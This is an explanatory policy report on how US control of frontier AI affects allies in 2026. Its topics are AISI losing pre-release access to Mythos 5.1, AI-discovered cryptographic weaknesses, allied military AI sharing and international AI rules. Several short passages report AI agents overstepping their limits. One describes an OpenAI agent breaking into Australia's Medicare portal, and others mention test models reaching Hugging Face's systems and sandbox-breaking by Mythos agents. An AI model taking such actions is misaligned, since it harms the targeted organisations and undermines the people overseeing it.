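On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without including AISI in its pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold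 new AI models*.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official also said that the companies were American and that the administration did the same with every new frontier model, according to Mint.

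The official was describing a first-adopter advantage. In June the government had said it was withholding a model because it might reach the wrong people. In September it said it wanted time to secure its own systems, and it did not suggest that AISI might leak anything. The request also followed the sequence set by the executive order, which put the American government first and trusted partners after it.

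The claim that this had always been the policy is hard to check. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late August, before its public release, which fits the claim only if American testers had gone first. An American review also cannot fully explain why Mythos 5.1 was withheld. Approved American organisations had been using the model since 1 September, and weeks later AISI still did not have it, so by then the restriction was protecting their head start.

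AISI's loss of access was narrower than the headlines implied. It lost Mythos 5.1 entirely and may also have lost early access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, though it could use the public versions once they launched on 22 September. Testing before release matters because developers can fix faults before they reach customers. The institute continued its work on GPT-6 Astra and kept its daily contact with the companies and its long-standing testing arrangements with developers. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

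The restriction did not last. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, describes this as a reversal by Washington. It cites the Telegraph's report that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked with technology executives. Access extended to the most sensitive models in November, when AISI was one of three outside bodies that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

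Britain had more to bargain with than most allies because AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind and developers benefit from its tests. It had recently published evidence of what it called unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5. An ally without such an institute could only have lobbied. Even so, Narayan cautioned that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

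Access also goes beyond testing. In the same speech, Narayan reported that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, which shows how much an allied government gains from using a strong model on its own systems. Since November, organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research have been able to apply for Mythos through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 to scan their code without joining a programme, Help Net Security reports. Allied companies have considerably better access than in July, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies and Commerce could still intervene.

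### The breach in Australia

Allies also depend on American companies to tell them what the companies' models have done. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it in the week of the UN General Assembly. He said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Business Standard describes it as one of the first known cases in which a rogue AI agent hacked a public agency.

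Ordinary company problems, such as embarrassment, fear of liability or a failure to notice, are more likely to have caused this delay than the motives that lead governments to withhold AI from allies. A warning to Canberra would have revealed no American capability worth protecting, and it would have let Australia close the hole in its portal. OpenAI had disclosed in July that models under test had reached Hugging Face's systems, so it was already looking into incidents of this kind about two months before the Australian government learned of the one that affected it.

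Australia belongs to the Five Eyes and joined Pax Silica at its start, but neither arrangement was designed to make a private developer report a breach to a foreign government. The disclosure came in the same week as news that the US government wanted to keep new models from AISI, one of the few public bodies outside the United States that had tested how such agents behave.

### Who heard about the cryptographic weaknesses

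In December the issue shifted from access to a model to a secret discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models separately, each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

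The companies told the US government first, "promptly" by their account, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then heard from its American partner through classified channels. At least one American company outside the two laboratories, the internet security firm Cloudflare, also received a private briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not yet give all the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Whether the NCSC or Cloudflare heard first is not public.

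On 2 December the NSA warned everyone that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in use, and urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards. The NCSC confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publicly claim it until 5 December. They have still not named the algorithms, published their methods or said exactly when they made their discoveries.

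Britain's position shows how originator control works in practice. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He told reporters that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Britain had been told the secret but could not pass it on to neighbours that Washington had not told.

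Some of those neighbours seem to have known little beyond what the press had reported. Kurir's *Amerikanci drže Evropsku uniju "u mraku"*, a Serbian summary of a Politico report, says that European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, asked whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms and expected the key facts to arrive late. Kurir's summary is second-hand and relies largely on unnamed officials, so it doesn't establish what every EU government knew. France or Germany, for example, may have received a classified briefing that they cannot mention.

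The Commission said publicly on 3 December that it shared the American concerns, but it announced no change to its timetable. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, saw no immediate and widespread threat. However, it warned that further advances might force organisations to shorten their deadlines considerably, according to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. The BSI advised organisations to list where they use cryptography and to start with the most sensitive uses. A ministry can follow that advice without knowing which algorithms are weak, but it may spend its first year replacing the wrong ones.

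Fear of leaks explains the secrecy about methods well. The weaknesses can be exploited only until they are fixed, and while a flaw in one company's browser can be patched in a day, fixing these requires millions of organisations to replace their systems. Most Americans know as little about the weaknesses as most Europeans do. Anthropic had been more open with earlier findings. It reports that when it published attacks on cryptographic schemes in July, it gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and that it had contacted the designers of one scheme, HAWK, in June to coordinate disclosure.

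Another explanation for the order of disclosure is urgency. The companies said that they had to move "responsibly and quickly", and that American laboratories were not the only ones doing such research. An attacker may find the same weaknesses, so each week of notice matters, and the United States and its closest intelligence partner had the most. There is no evidence that Washington used the secret to extract anything from its allies.

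Officials in other countries will still wonder what else the NSA might do with it. The agency protects American communications and reads foreign ones. A country that switches to new cryptography protects its future messages, but anyone who recorded its old ones can decrypt them once a method becomes available. By urging everyone to switch, the NSA is giving up future intelligence, which counts against the most suspicious interpretation, but it keeps everything it has already collected.

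The timetables for moving to post-quantum cryptography also differ. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the methods, had planned to move their own systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The EU's plan allows critical infrastructure until the end of 2030. Size explains part of the gap, since two young companies can replace their systems faster than 27 countries can. Britain, which knows at least something of the discovery, has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse insisted that such dates "aren't optional". The Commission has proposed a Quantum Act that would let it impose binding deadlines if advances in codebreaking justify them. The Commission could use that power well only if it knew what the companies have told Washington.

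## Can allied forces fight with AI they do not share?

Allied forces can fight together without giving each other their AI models or raw data. They do need interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange data and work together. How much they lose by withholding models and raw data depends on the task.

### A borrowed missile-site detector

Suppose country A trains a program to find surface-to-air missile sites in aerial pictures, and country B's air force borrows it to plan a raid. Every picture has to be in an agreed format, with its location, time and resolution in set fields. The two countries also need the same definition of a missile site. If A labels an empty launch position as a site and B does not, their officers will disagree about the same picture. Before the raid, B also needs fresh targeting data, such as where the launchers stood an hour ago,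 and A may have the only satellite overhead.

Even with all this in place, the program may work badly for B. Suppose B searches 10,000 squares, 20 of which contain a missile site. The program finds 90 per cent of the sites and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the empty squares on pictures like those it was built from. It would then flag 18 sites and about 100 empty squares, so roughly one alert in seven would be right. But A built it from satellite pictures of desert, and B's pictures come from drones over snowy forest. If the program now finds 60 per cent of the sites and raises false alarms on 3 per cent of the empty squares, it flags 12 sites and about 300 empty squares. Only one alert in 26 is right, and B's pilots face eight undetected sites instead of two.

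These figures are invented, but the problem is general. Missile sites are rare, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate can make false alerts far outnumber real ones. B's commander can learn little from the accuracy that A measured, and B can find the true figures only by testing the program on its own labelled pictures. To improve them, either B needs the model's parameters so that it can train the program further, or A needs B's pictures. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* predicts the same problem with underwater sensors. If partners share data unevenly, their systems can behave differently in the same conditions, and crews stop trusting them.

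### Unequal forces and less time

Lin-Greenberg argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that unequal AI will strain the sharing of military burdens. NATO had a similar problem in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when a handful of allies did most of the work because many members had few precision-guided weapons or too little training to use them. Domestic politics can also make burdens unequal. In one survey, 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans, and the German or South Korean government might forbid an ally to use them from its territory.

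The gap between NATO members is smaller than it looked in 2020, because any member can now download a capable open-weight model. Members can also specialise. Estonia, for example, is small but has expertise in cyber warfare, and it has had a leading role in writing NATO's cyber doctrine. But members still need secure computers, labelled images and trained staff to use a downloaded model, and poorer members are likely to lack these for longer than richer ones.

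The least protected member's files are also the easiest place for an enemy to plant false data. In one experiment, researchers planted false examples in the training data of a program that reads street signs, and it then mistook stop signs for speed limits. An alliance that suspected such tampering could go back to checking pictures by hand, but it would lose the speed it adopted the program for.

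Speed is also a difficulty, because NATO's 32 governments need time to consult. Until 1978, analysts expected that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave NATO's leaders a week to choose a response. Soviet modernisation cut the preparation time to 14 days and left NATO's leaders four days to decide. NATO responded by letting senior commanders order some defensive measures without waiting for political approval, and it later considered similar powers for missile defence.

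Lin-Greenberg thinks allies could handle AI-speed warfare the same way, at the risk that a junior officer uses force when governments would have refused. An ally that does not control the software and agrees in advance to act on its alerts also gives up the chance to object, and relies on a system it may never have tested.

### NATO's choice of Maven

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024, with principles such as traceability and a call for common testing. Its largest practical step was buying the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, a purchase completed on 25 March 2025 according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Maven connects command systems that could not previously exchange data and uses AI to help staff find targets and plan operations. Janes reports that the purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in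 NATO's history, and that nine member states were already using Maven.

NATO (2026) reports that Maven met all the technical requirements of the alliance's operational command on 22 June 2026, and that a NATO security board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. NATO also states that Maven can run any AI model, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta. Being able to replace the model is valuable after a summer in which one American letter disabled two models, but Palantir's own software is much harder to replace.

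In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge, says Maven checks each user's identity and need to know before showing a record. A Polish and a Turkish officer can therefore work on one map and see different things. His team had connected 15 systems in under a year, along with products from French, German, Finnish and British companies. Such controls, like release markings, work better for documents and map symbols than for models trained on several countries' secrets.

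NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters that he had yet to find anything that handled such varied data as flexibly as Palantir, according to CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*. Pierre Vandier, the French admiral who leads NATO's transformation command, said that Palantir had no real rival today, according to *NATO tippjuht*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. Vandier's statement is better evidence than Grynkewich's because France is building a competitor.

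Several members are nevertheless preparing to do without Palantir. France wants its own platform, Arcadia, ready for the field by mid-2027. Germany's shortlist reportedly leaves Palantir out, and a person familiar with it told Reuters that the candidates could, within a year, do about 80 per cent of what the army needs. The Netherlands wants to replace the Palantir software it uses with a European alternative within two years. ERR's *Euroopa otsib viise Palantiri-sõltuvusest vabanemiseks* reports that six countries have shown interest in Artemis, an AI system that Thales built for the French army, though the claim comes from one of the system's architects.

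Palantir says that NATO's Maven system has no "kill switch". But software used in war needs constant updates and support from engineers, and Washington could order an American company to stop providing either. Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) describes some of Europe's fears about American technology as real and others as alarmist. The fear of a sudden Maven shutdown is closer to alarmist, since American forces in Europe would also lose the shared picture of the battlefield. It is easier to imagine updates and support gradually declining after a political quarrel.

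Replacing Palantir country by country could recreate the problem that NATO bought Maven to solve. Germany's army chief, Christian Freuding, told a Berlin conference in November, "We always fight in alliances." At the Ankara summit in July, the allies pledged to make their AI models and a planned "warfighting cloud" interoperable. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* warns that the allies will become dependent if the common standards are based on American software. A standard that NATO owns and publishes would let France use Arcadia and Germany use something else. Vandier wants this kind of open system so that members can change suppliers.

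### The fighter that nobody could lead

Allies can also build a system together, but Europe's most ambitious attempt shows that this is hard. France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned a new fighter, drones to fly beside it and a "combat cloud", a network to pass data between the aircraft.

The dispute was mainly about the fighter. Dassault, the French manufacturer, wanted clear authority over its design and the choice of suppliers, and was reluctant to hand over techniques it had paid to develop. Airbus, which represents German interests, wanted an equal partnership and enough knowledge to maintain and modify the aircraft. The air forces also wanted different fighters, because France needs one that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. The governments missed their late-2025 deadline for settling the next stage.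 In November that year, the Financial Times reported that officials were discussing whether to drop the joint aircraft and keep the combat cloud.

Each side wanted to keep its engineers and be able to act alone, which was enough to cause this without spies or a hostile ally. Governments want their own AI for the same reasons. The cloud was easier to agree on because a common network lets each country keep its own aircraft and most of its secrets.

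### AUKUS, the best case for sharing

If any allies could share military AI fully, they should be the members of AUKUS, the 2021 partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. All three belong to the Five Eyes intelligence group. Pillar I of AUKUS will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers advanced technology in eight areas, including AI and autonomy, undersea warfare, quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare and hypersonic weapons.

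In April 2024 the US Commerce Department dropped most of its export licence requirements for Australia and Britain. From September 2024 the State Department let approved companies and agencies in the three countries trade most military goods and technical data without a licence, though a list of excluded technologies still needs one. To get easier access to American technology, Australia and Britain had to show that their own export controls were comparable, so Australia made it harder to pass sensitive technology to other countries.

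In an early trial in England in April 2023, the three countries' drones searched for military targets as one swarm, and the partners swapped AI models and retrained them during the flights. In December 2023, the defence ministers announced common algorithms for their P-8 patrol aircraft, which would let each country's crews process data from the others' sonar buoys.

Three years later, hardly any of this work has become standard equipment. In May 2026 the partners announced their first "signature project", a set of sensors and other devices for underwater drones. Britain will lead work on three of them: a high-resolution sonar, a sensor for detecting submarines and a device that disrupts underwater threats without explosives (Ministry of Defence, *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*). All three navies should be able to use them from 2027. In October 2026 the partners tested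 equipment together off San Diego, where Australia planned to use some of the payloads it had developed for its own underwater and surface drones (Defence Ministers, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, 2026).

Shephard Media's *Five years on* notes that the AUKUS governments have not said publicly what comes next. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief by Bryce Barros, warns of activity that doesn't consistently produce equipment for the forces. Barros would start with a military problem that all three countries share, then look for technology. The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn't focused* had already reported in 2025 that Abraham Denmark, who helped to establish AUKUS, and Charles Edel had called its priorities "too broad and unfocused". The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) accepts that critics see a "solution in search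 of a problem" but insists that the programme is making progress.

Experience with Pillar II suggests that allies need more than permission to share. Washington removed much of the legal barrier in 2024, and the delays since then have come more from scattered aims and slow purchasing than from secrecy. Membership also gave allies no general right to American AI, as Britain found when it lost early access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Even within a joint system, allies may not have equal access. The Lowy Institute points out that access rules will decide who sees a live feed from the underwater sensors and who gets a briefing afterwards.

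### Support that slows or stops

Ukraine's experience is the best evidence of what a cut-off from a partner's technology does to an army, because no NATO member has tested such dependence in war as thoroughly. Ukraine has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, so the risk to allies may be lower than its experience suggests.

The first dispute was with an American company, SpaceX. In 2022 Ukrainian drone boats heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection to Starlink, its satellite internet service, and washed ashore. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) attributes this to a decision by SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, not to activate the service there. Musk said that switching it on at Ukraine's request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, answered that the ships had gone on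 to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

In March 2025 the American government stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office. CIA director John Ratcliffe said the pause would "go away" once Zelensky was clearly committed to peace, according to the Daily Herald. Zelensky had already called the quarrel regrettable and said Ukraine was ready to negotiate. The American company Maxar confirmed that the government had also suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images supplied through an official programme. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire, and Washington agreed to resume military aid and intelligence sharing (Kakissis, Kelemen and Beardsley, 2025, *The US will resume Ukraine military aid and intelligence*).

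This was coercion, with a demand, a concession and a reward, though Washington presented it as pressure for peace. Ukraine might have accepted the ceasefire anyway, but every government that relies on American intelligence could see how quickly Washington could apply such pressure.

In 2026 the White House limited what allies could buy from a private supplier. During the war with Iran, the American satellite company Planet Labs announced that, at the White House's request, it would indefinitely withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, releasing them only case by case, for urgent needs or when it judged release to be in the public interest. The obvious military reason is to keep Iran from using the pictures to find targets or judge the damage from its strikes. Gupta objects that this left the world to follow the war through "US-approved facts". An ally with its own satellites,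 or a contract with Europe's Airbus, lost less than one that relied on Planet.

The latest case is the hardest to judge because nobody accepts responsibility for it. Ukrainian drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, because Russia struggles to jam it. On the night of 13 October 2026, their receivers began to lose the signal above about 100 miles (161 kilometres) an hour. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), full speed returned on 24 October, Zelensky reported new limits on 12 November, and by the end of the month they applied only over territory that Russia occupies. While the limit covered the whole country, interceptor drones could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered drones. Pilots also told the Wall Street Journal, in Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, that they now needed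 more drones to hit each target.

Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order to limit Ukraine's use of Starshield came from the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called that false. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Elon Musk gave the order after talking to members of the administration. Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." Musk first said that the US government controlled Starshield, then that SpaceX was behind the restriction (*Elon Musk says SpaceX was behind Starlink restriction that disrupted Ukraine’s defences*, The Irish Times, 2026). SpaceX told Ukraine's defence ministry that there was no restriction, only a technical problem.

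The technical explanation is the weakest. LB.ua's *Сибіга* (2026) reports that Ukraine tested its receivers in EU countries and found that they lost the signal only over Ukraine. A fault would also be unlikely to stop at the front line. SpaceX had imposed a speed limit in February to stop Russian forces from using Starlink on their drones, so it knew how to restrict the service. None of this shows who made the decision. On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that limits remained, while Rubio said he had checked that Starlink worked and that the Starshield contract was not final.

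In June Gupta had described this danger for AI as a "soft kill switch". A supplier could slow a model, make it less accurate or substitute an older version, and deny having done so. Ukraine noticed the speed limit because drones fell out of contact, but a ministry might not notice a slightly worse model. It could protect itself by giving the model the same test questions every day and recording the answers. Gupta also proposes that contracts forbid suppliers to withdraw service during a war, but such a clause would not bind a government that ordered the withdrawal.

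Ukraine's substitutes all have drawbacks. The Israeli satellite service HiSKY works even inside Russia but needs specialists on each mission. Europe's OneWeb has a much smaller network and more expensive receivers. Relaying signals from drone to drone requires expensive equipment and delays the video. Many drones would have to go back to the factory before they could use any other system. Ukraine could have reduced this work by designing them for two networks from the start.

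### What works without full sharing

Allies have several ways to work together while keeping some of their AI or data to themselves.

| Arrangement | What an ally hands over | Where allies have used it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interface | Selected data in a common format | NATO's network in Afghanistan; Maven | Adapting every national system, and dependence on whoever runs the shared one |
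| Sending the model to the data | The model's parameters | AUKUS drone trials | The owner cannot recall the copy |
| Training in turns | Changes to a common model | Mostly civilian research | The changes can reveal secrets or carry tampering |
| Outputs only | Reports, alerts or coordinates | Everyday intelligence sharing | The recipient cannot check them |

The shared interface has the best record. In Afghanistan, more than three dozen countries arrived with computer networks that could not communicate with each other, so their forces had no common picture of the battlefield. NATO negotiated sharing agreements and built the Afghan Mission Network, which worked well enough to become the basis for a permanent system. Lin-Greenberg cautions that connecting computers is much easier than making AI systems work together. In the missile-site example, a common format would let A's program read B's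 pictures, but it would not make the program better at recognising launchers in snow.

If country A sends its model to country B, B can retrain it at home without showing A its pictures. But A has to trust B with the parameters for as long as they are worth stealing. That risk is easier to accept for a narrow detector, which reveals little outside its task, than for a frontier model. Allies can also train a common model in turns, with each country improving it on its own data and passing on only the changes to the model. However, a careful adversary can sometimes reconstruct training data from those changes, and a dishonest or hacked member can corrupt the model for everyone.

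Sharing only outputs is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to stop, but it can make commanders too confident. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a launcher is hidden in a wood, and a detector is nine times as likely to raise an alert if the launcher is there as if it isn't. One alert raises the chance to 50 per cent. A second alert from an ally's independent detector raises it to 90 per cent. But if both detectors used the same satellite picture, the second alert may add nothing, leaving the chance close to 50 per cent. A commander who doesn't know where the alerts came from could order a strike believing the chance is 90 per cent.

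Allies can avoid this mistake without revealing their sensors. Each could attach a coded label to its alerts that shows whether two alerts rest on the same picture, but not whose picture it was or how it was taken. The recipient should also ask how often the detector raises false alarms on pictures like the recipient's own. The detector's owner can supply that figure without handing over the model if the recipient lends it a few hundred labelled pictures.

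## What has withholding done to international AI rules?

Secrecy has kept international AI rules weak, but it explains little about which governments join them. Under President Biden, the United States helped write several sets of rules while closely guarding its own technology. Under President Trump, it has rejected most rules it did not write.

### Why rules need disclosure

A common rule works only if governments agree on the facts, can check one another's systems and expect others to comply. Governments have to exchange incident reports and test results to agree on how dangerous a model is, but they guard this information for fear of leaks. To check a system, inspectors need access to the model and the test methods. A government has to open some of its records to convince others that it is complying, perhaps including records on military and intelligence use.

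An example with invented numbers shows why inspection matters. Suppose two allies agree that their developers will test every strong model for 30 days before release. Each country gains 10 if both keep the rule and nothing if both break it. If only one keeps it, that country loses 18, because the other's companies take its customers, and the other gains 4. Keeping the rule is then the better choice only if a government thinks its ally is more than 75 per cent likely to keep it too.

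Suppose the government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its ally is complying, which is too low for it to keep the rule itself. If its inspectors would catch half of all violations and they find none, the chance rises to 82 per cent and the government keeps the rule. If the ally shows the inspectors so little that they would catch only one violation in ten, a clean report raises the chance to just 72 per cent. That is still too low, so the rule fails even if the ally complied throughout.

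Some of the difficulty of checking compliance with AI rules would remain even if allies hid nothing from one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and trained experts could confirm the result independently. AI has no comparable measurement, and researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks have not yet produced evidence that all specialists would accept. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) adds that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal why it gives a particular answer.

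### What dependent states stand to lose

A dependent state also has to ask who benefits from a safety rule. Suppose a treaty let only licensed laboratories train frontier models, and every laboratory that qualified was American or Chinese. The treaty might prevent accidents, but it would also stop other countries from ever competing.

The negotiators of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. They eased it by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up such weapons. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), written less than two weeks before the June order, cites the treaty as an example of American leadership that Washington should repeat for AI. Withholding has since made a similar American promise of access harder to believe, and so has made it harder to offer dependent states something in return for accepting limits.

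China encourages the suspicion that safety rules serve American interests. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control AI, and criticised Anthropic for withholding its most powerful models from China. The complaint also partly serves China's commercial interests, since it has its own models to promote.

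On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil, Russia and Serbia, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that China promotes (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). Scott and Pan write that Beijing courts poorer countries by offering open-source technology, while American companies sell closed models. Some founding members, such as Russia and Cuba, would probably have joined a Chinese-led body whatever Washington did with its models.

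### What the frameworks oblige states to do

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the risks, and provide remedies to people whose rights AI has violated. Britain, the EU, Israel and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. Although most of the signatories are on friendly terms, they agreed to keep the most secret uses of AI out of the treaty. Under Article 3, a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided that they respect international law, and national defence is excluded altogether.

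The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Leading companies agreed to report on how they follow it, but the code doesn't require governments to disclose how they use AI. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes the G7's 2025 summit in Canada as a retreat, because its main AI statement was about prosperity and adoption.

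In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments. Neither covers military uses. The panel summarises existing research, so it depends on what companies and governments choose to publish, and it does not prescribe policy. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. In September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad.

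The AI security institutes also have a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Members develop common testing methods but have no duty to share results. Joint tests are easiest on models that nobody is withholding, and the members' first joint exercise tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. An agreement between Britain and the United States earlier that year similarly provided for at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model" (ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*).

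The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration is not binding, and more than 50 states endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states undertake to review the legality of their systems, train operators and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to make the design of such systems transparent and open to audit, but only to their own defence personnel.

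The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding text with 20 principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged states to share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". The text, REAIM (2026), also calls for knowledge-sharing to narrow gaps between regions. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements by late February, against more than 60 for the 2024 text and more than 50 for the 2023 one. The 2026 text was also the first from REAIM that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

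The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 states, including Britain, France, Germany and Canada. It covers 24 of NATO's 32 members. The missing members are the United States, Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the Baltic states rely heavily on American protection against Russia and may not want to sign what Washington has refused. But the list doesn't include reasons for absence, and a government can be missing only because it hasn't completed the paperwork.

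UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had a mandate to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Any party can block a text, including Russia and the United States, which both voted in November 2025 against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons that more than 150 states supported. Even if the group had agreed on a text, it would only have been material for a later negotiation, and the convention has no inspectors.

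| Framework | Binding? | American position | Treatment of national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | No | Joined under Biden | Covers companies, not governments' own use |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Launched it under Biden | Transparency only to a state's own defence personnel |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify | Signed under Biden | National security exempt, defence excluded |
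| Institutes' network, 2024 | No | Hosted the first meeting under Biden | Members choose what to share |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | No | Voted against the panel's members under Trump | Military uses excluded |
| REAIM text, 2026 | No | Refused under Trump | Sharing only "where consistent with national security" |

### September 2026 at the UN

Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported on 1 September that Washington would press the G20, a group of the largest economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies. The next day all its members, including China, Russia and the EU, agreed to the "Carolina Principles" at a meeting in North Carolina, a diplomatic victory for the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, co-hosted the meeting, according to its *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes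 with Consensus Statement* (2026). Under the principles, which are not binding, governments should rely on existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and reserve new regulation for problems that those rules cannot address, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*.

On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according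 to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

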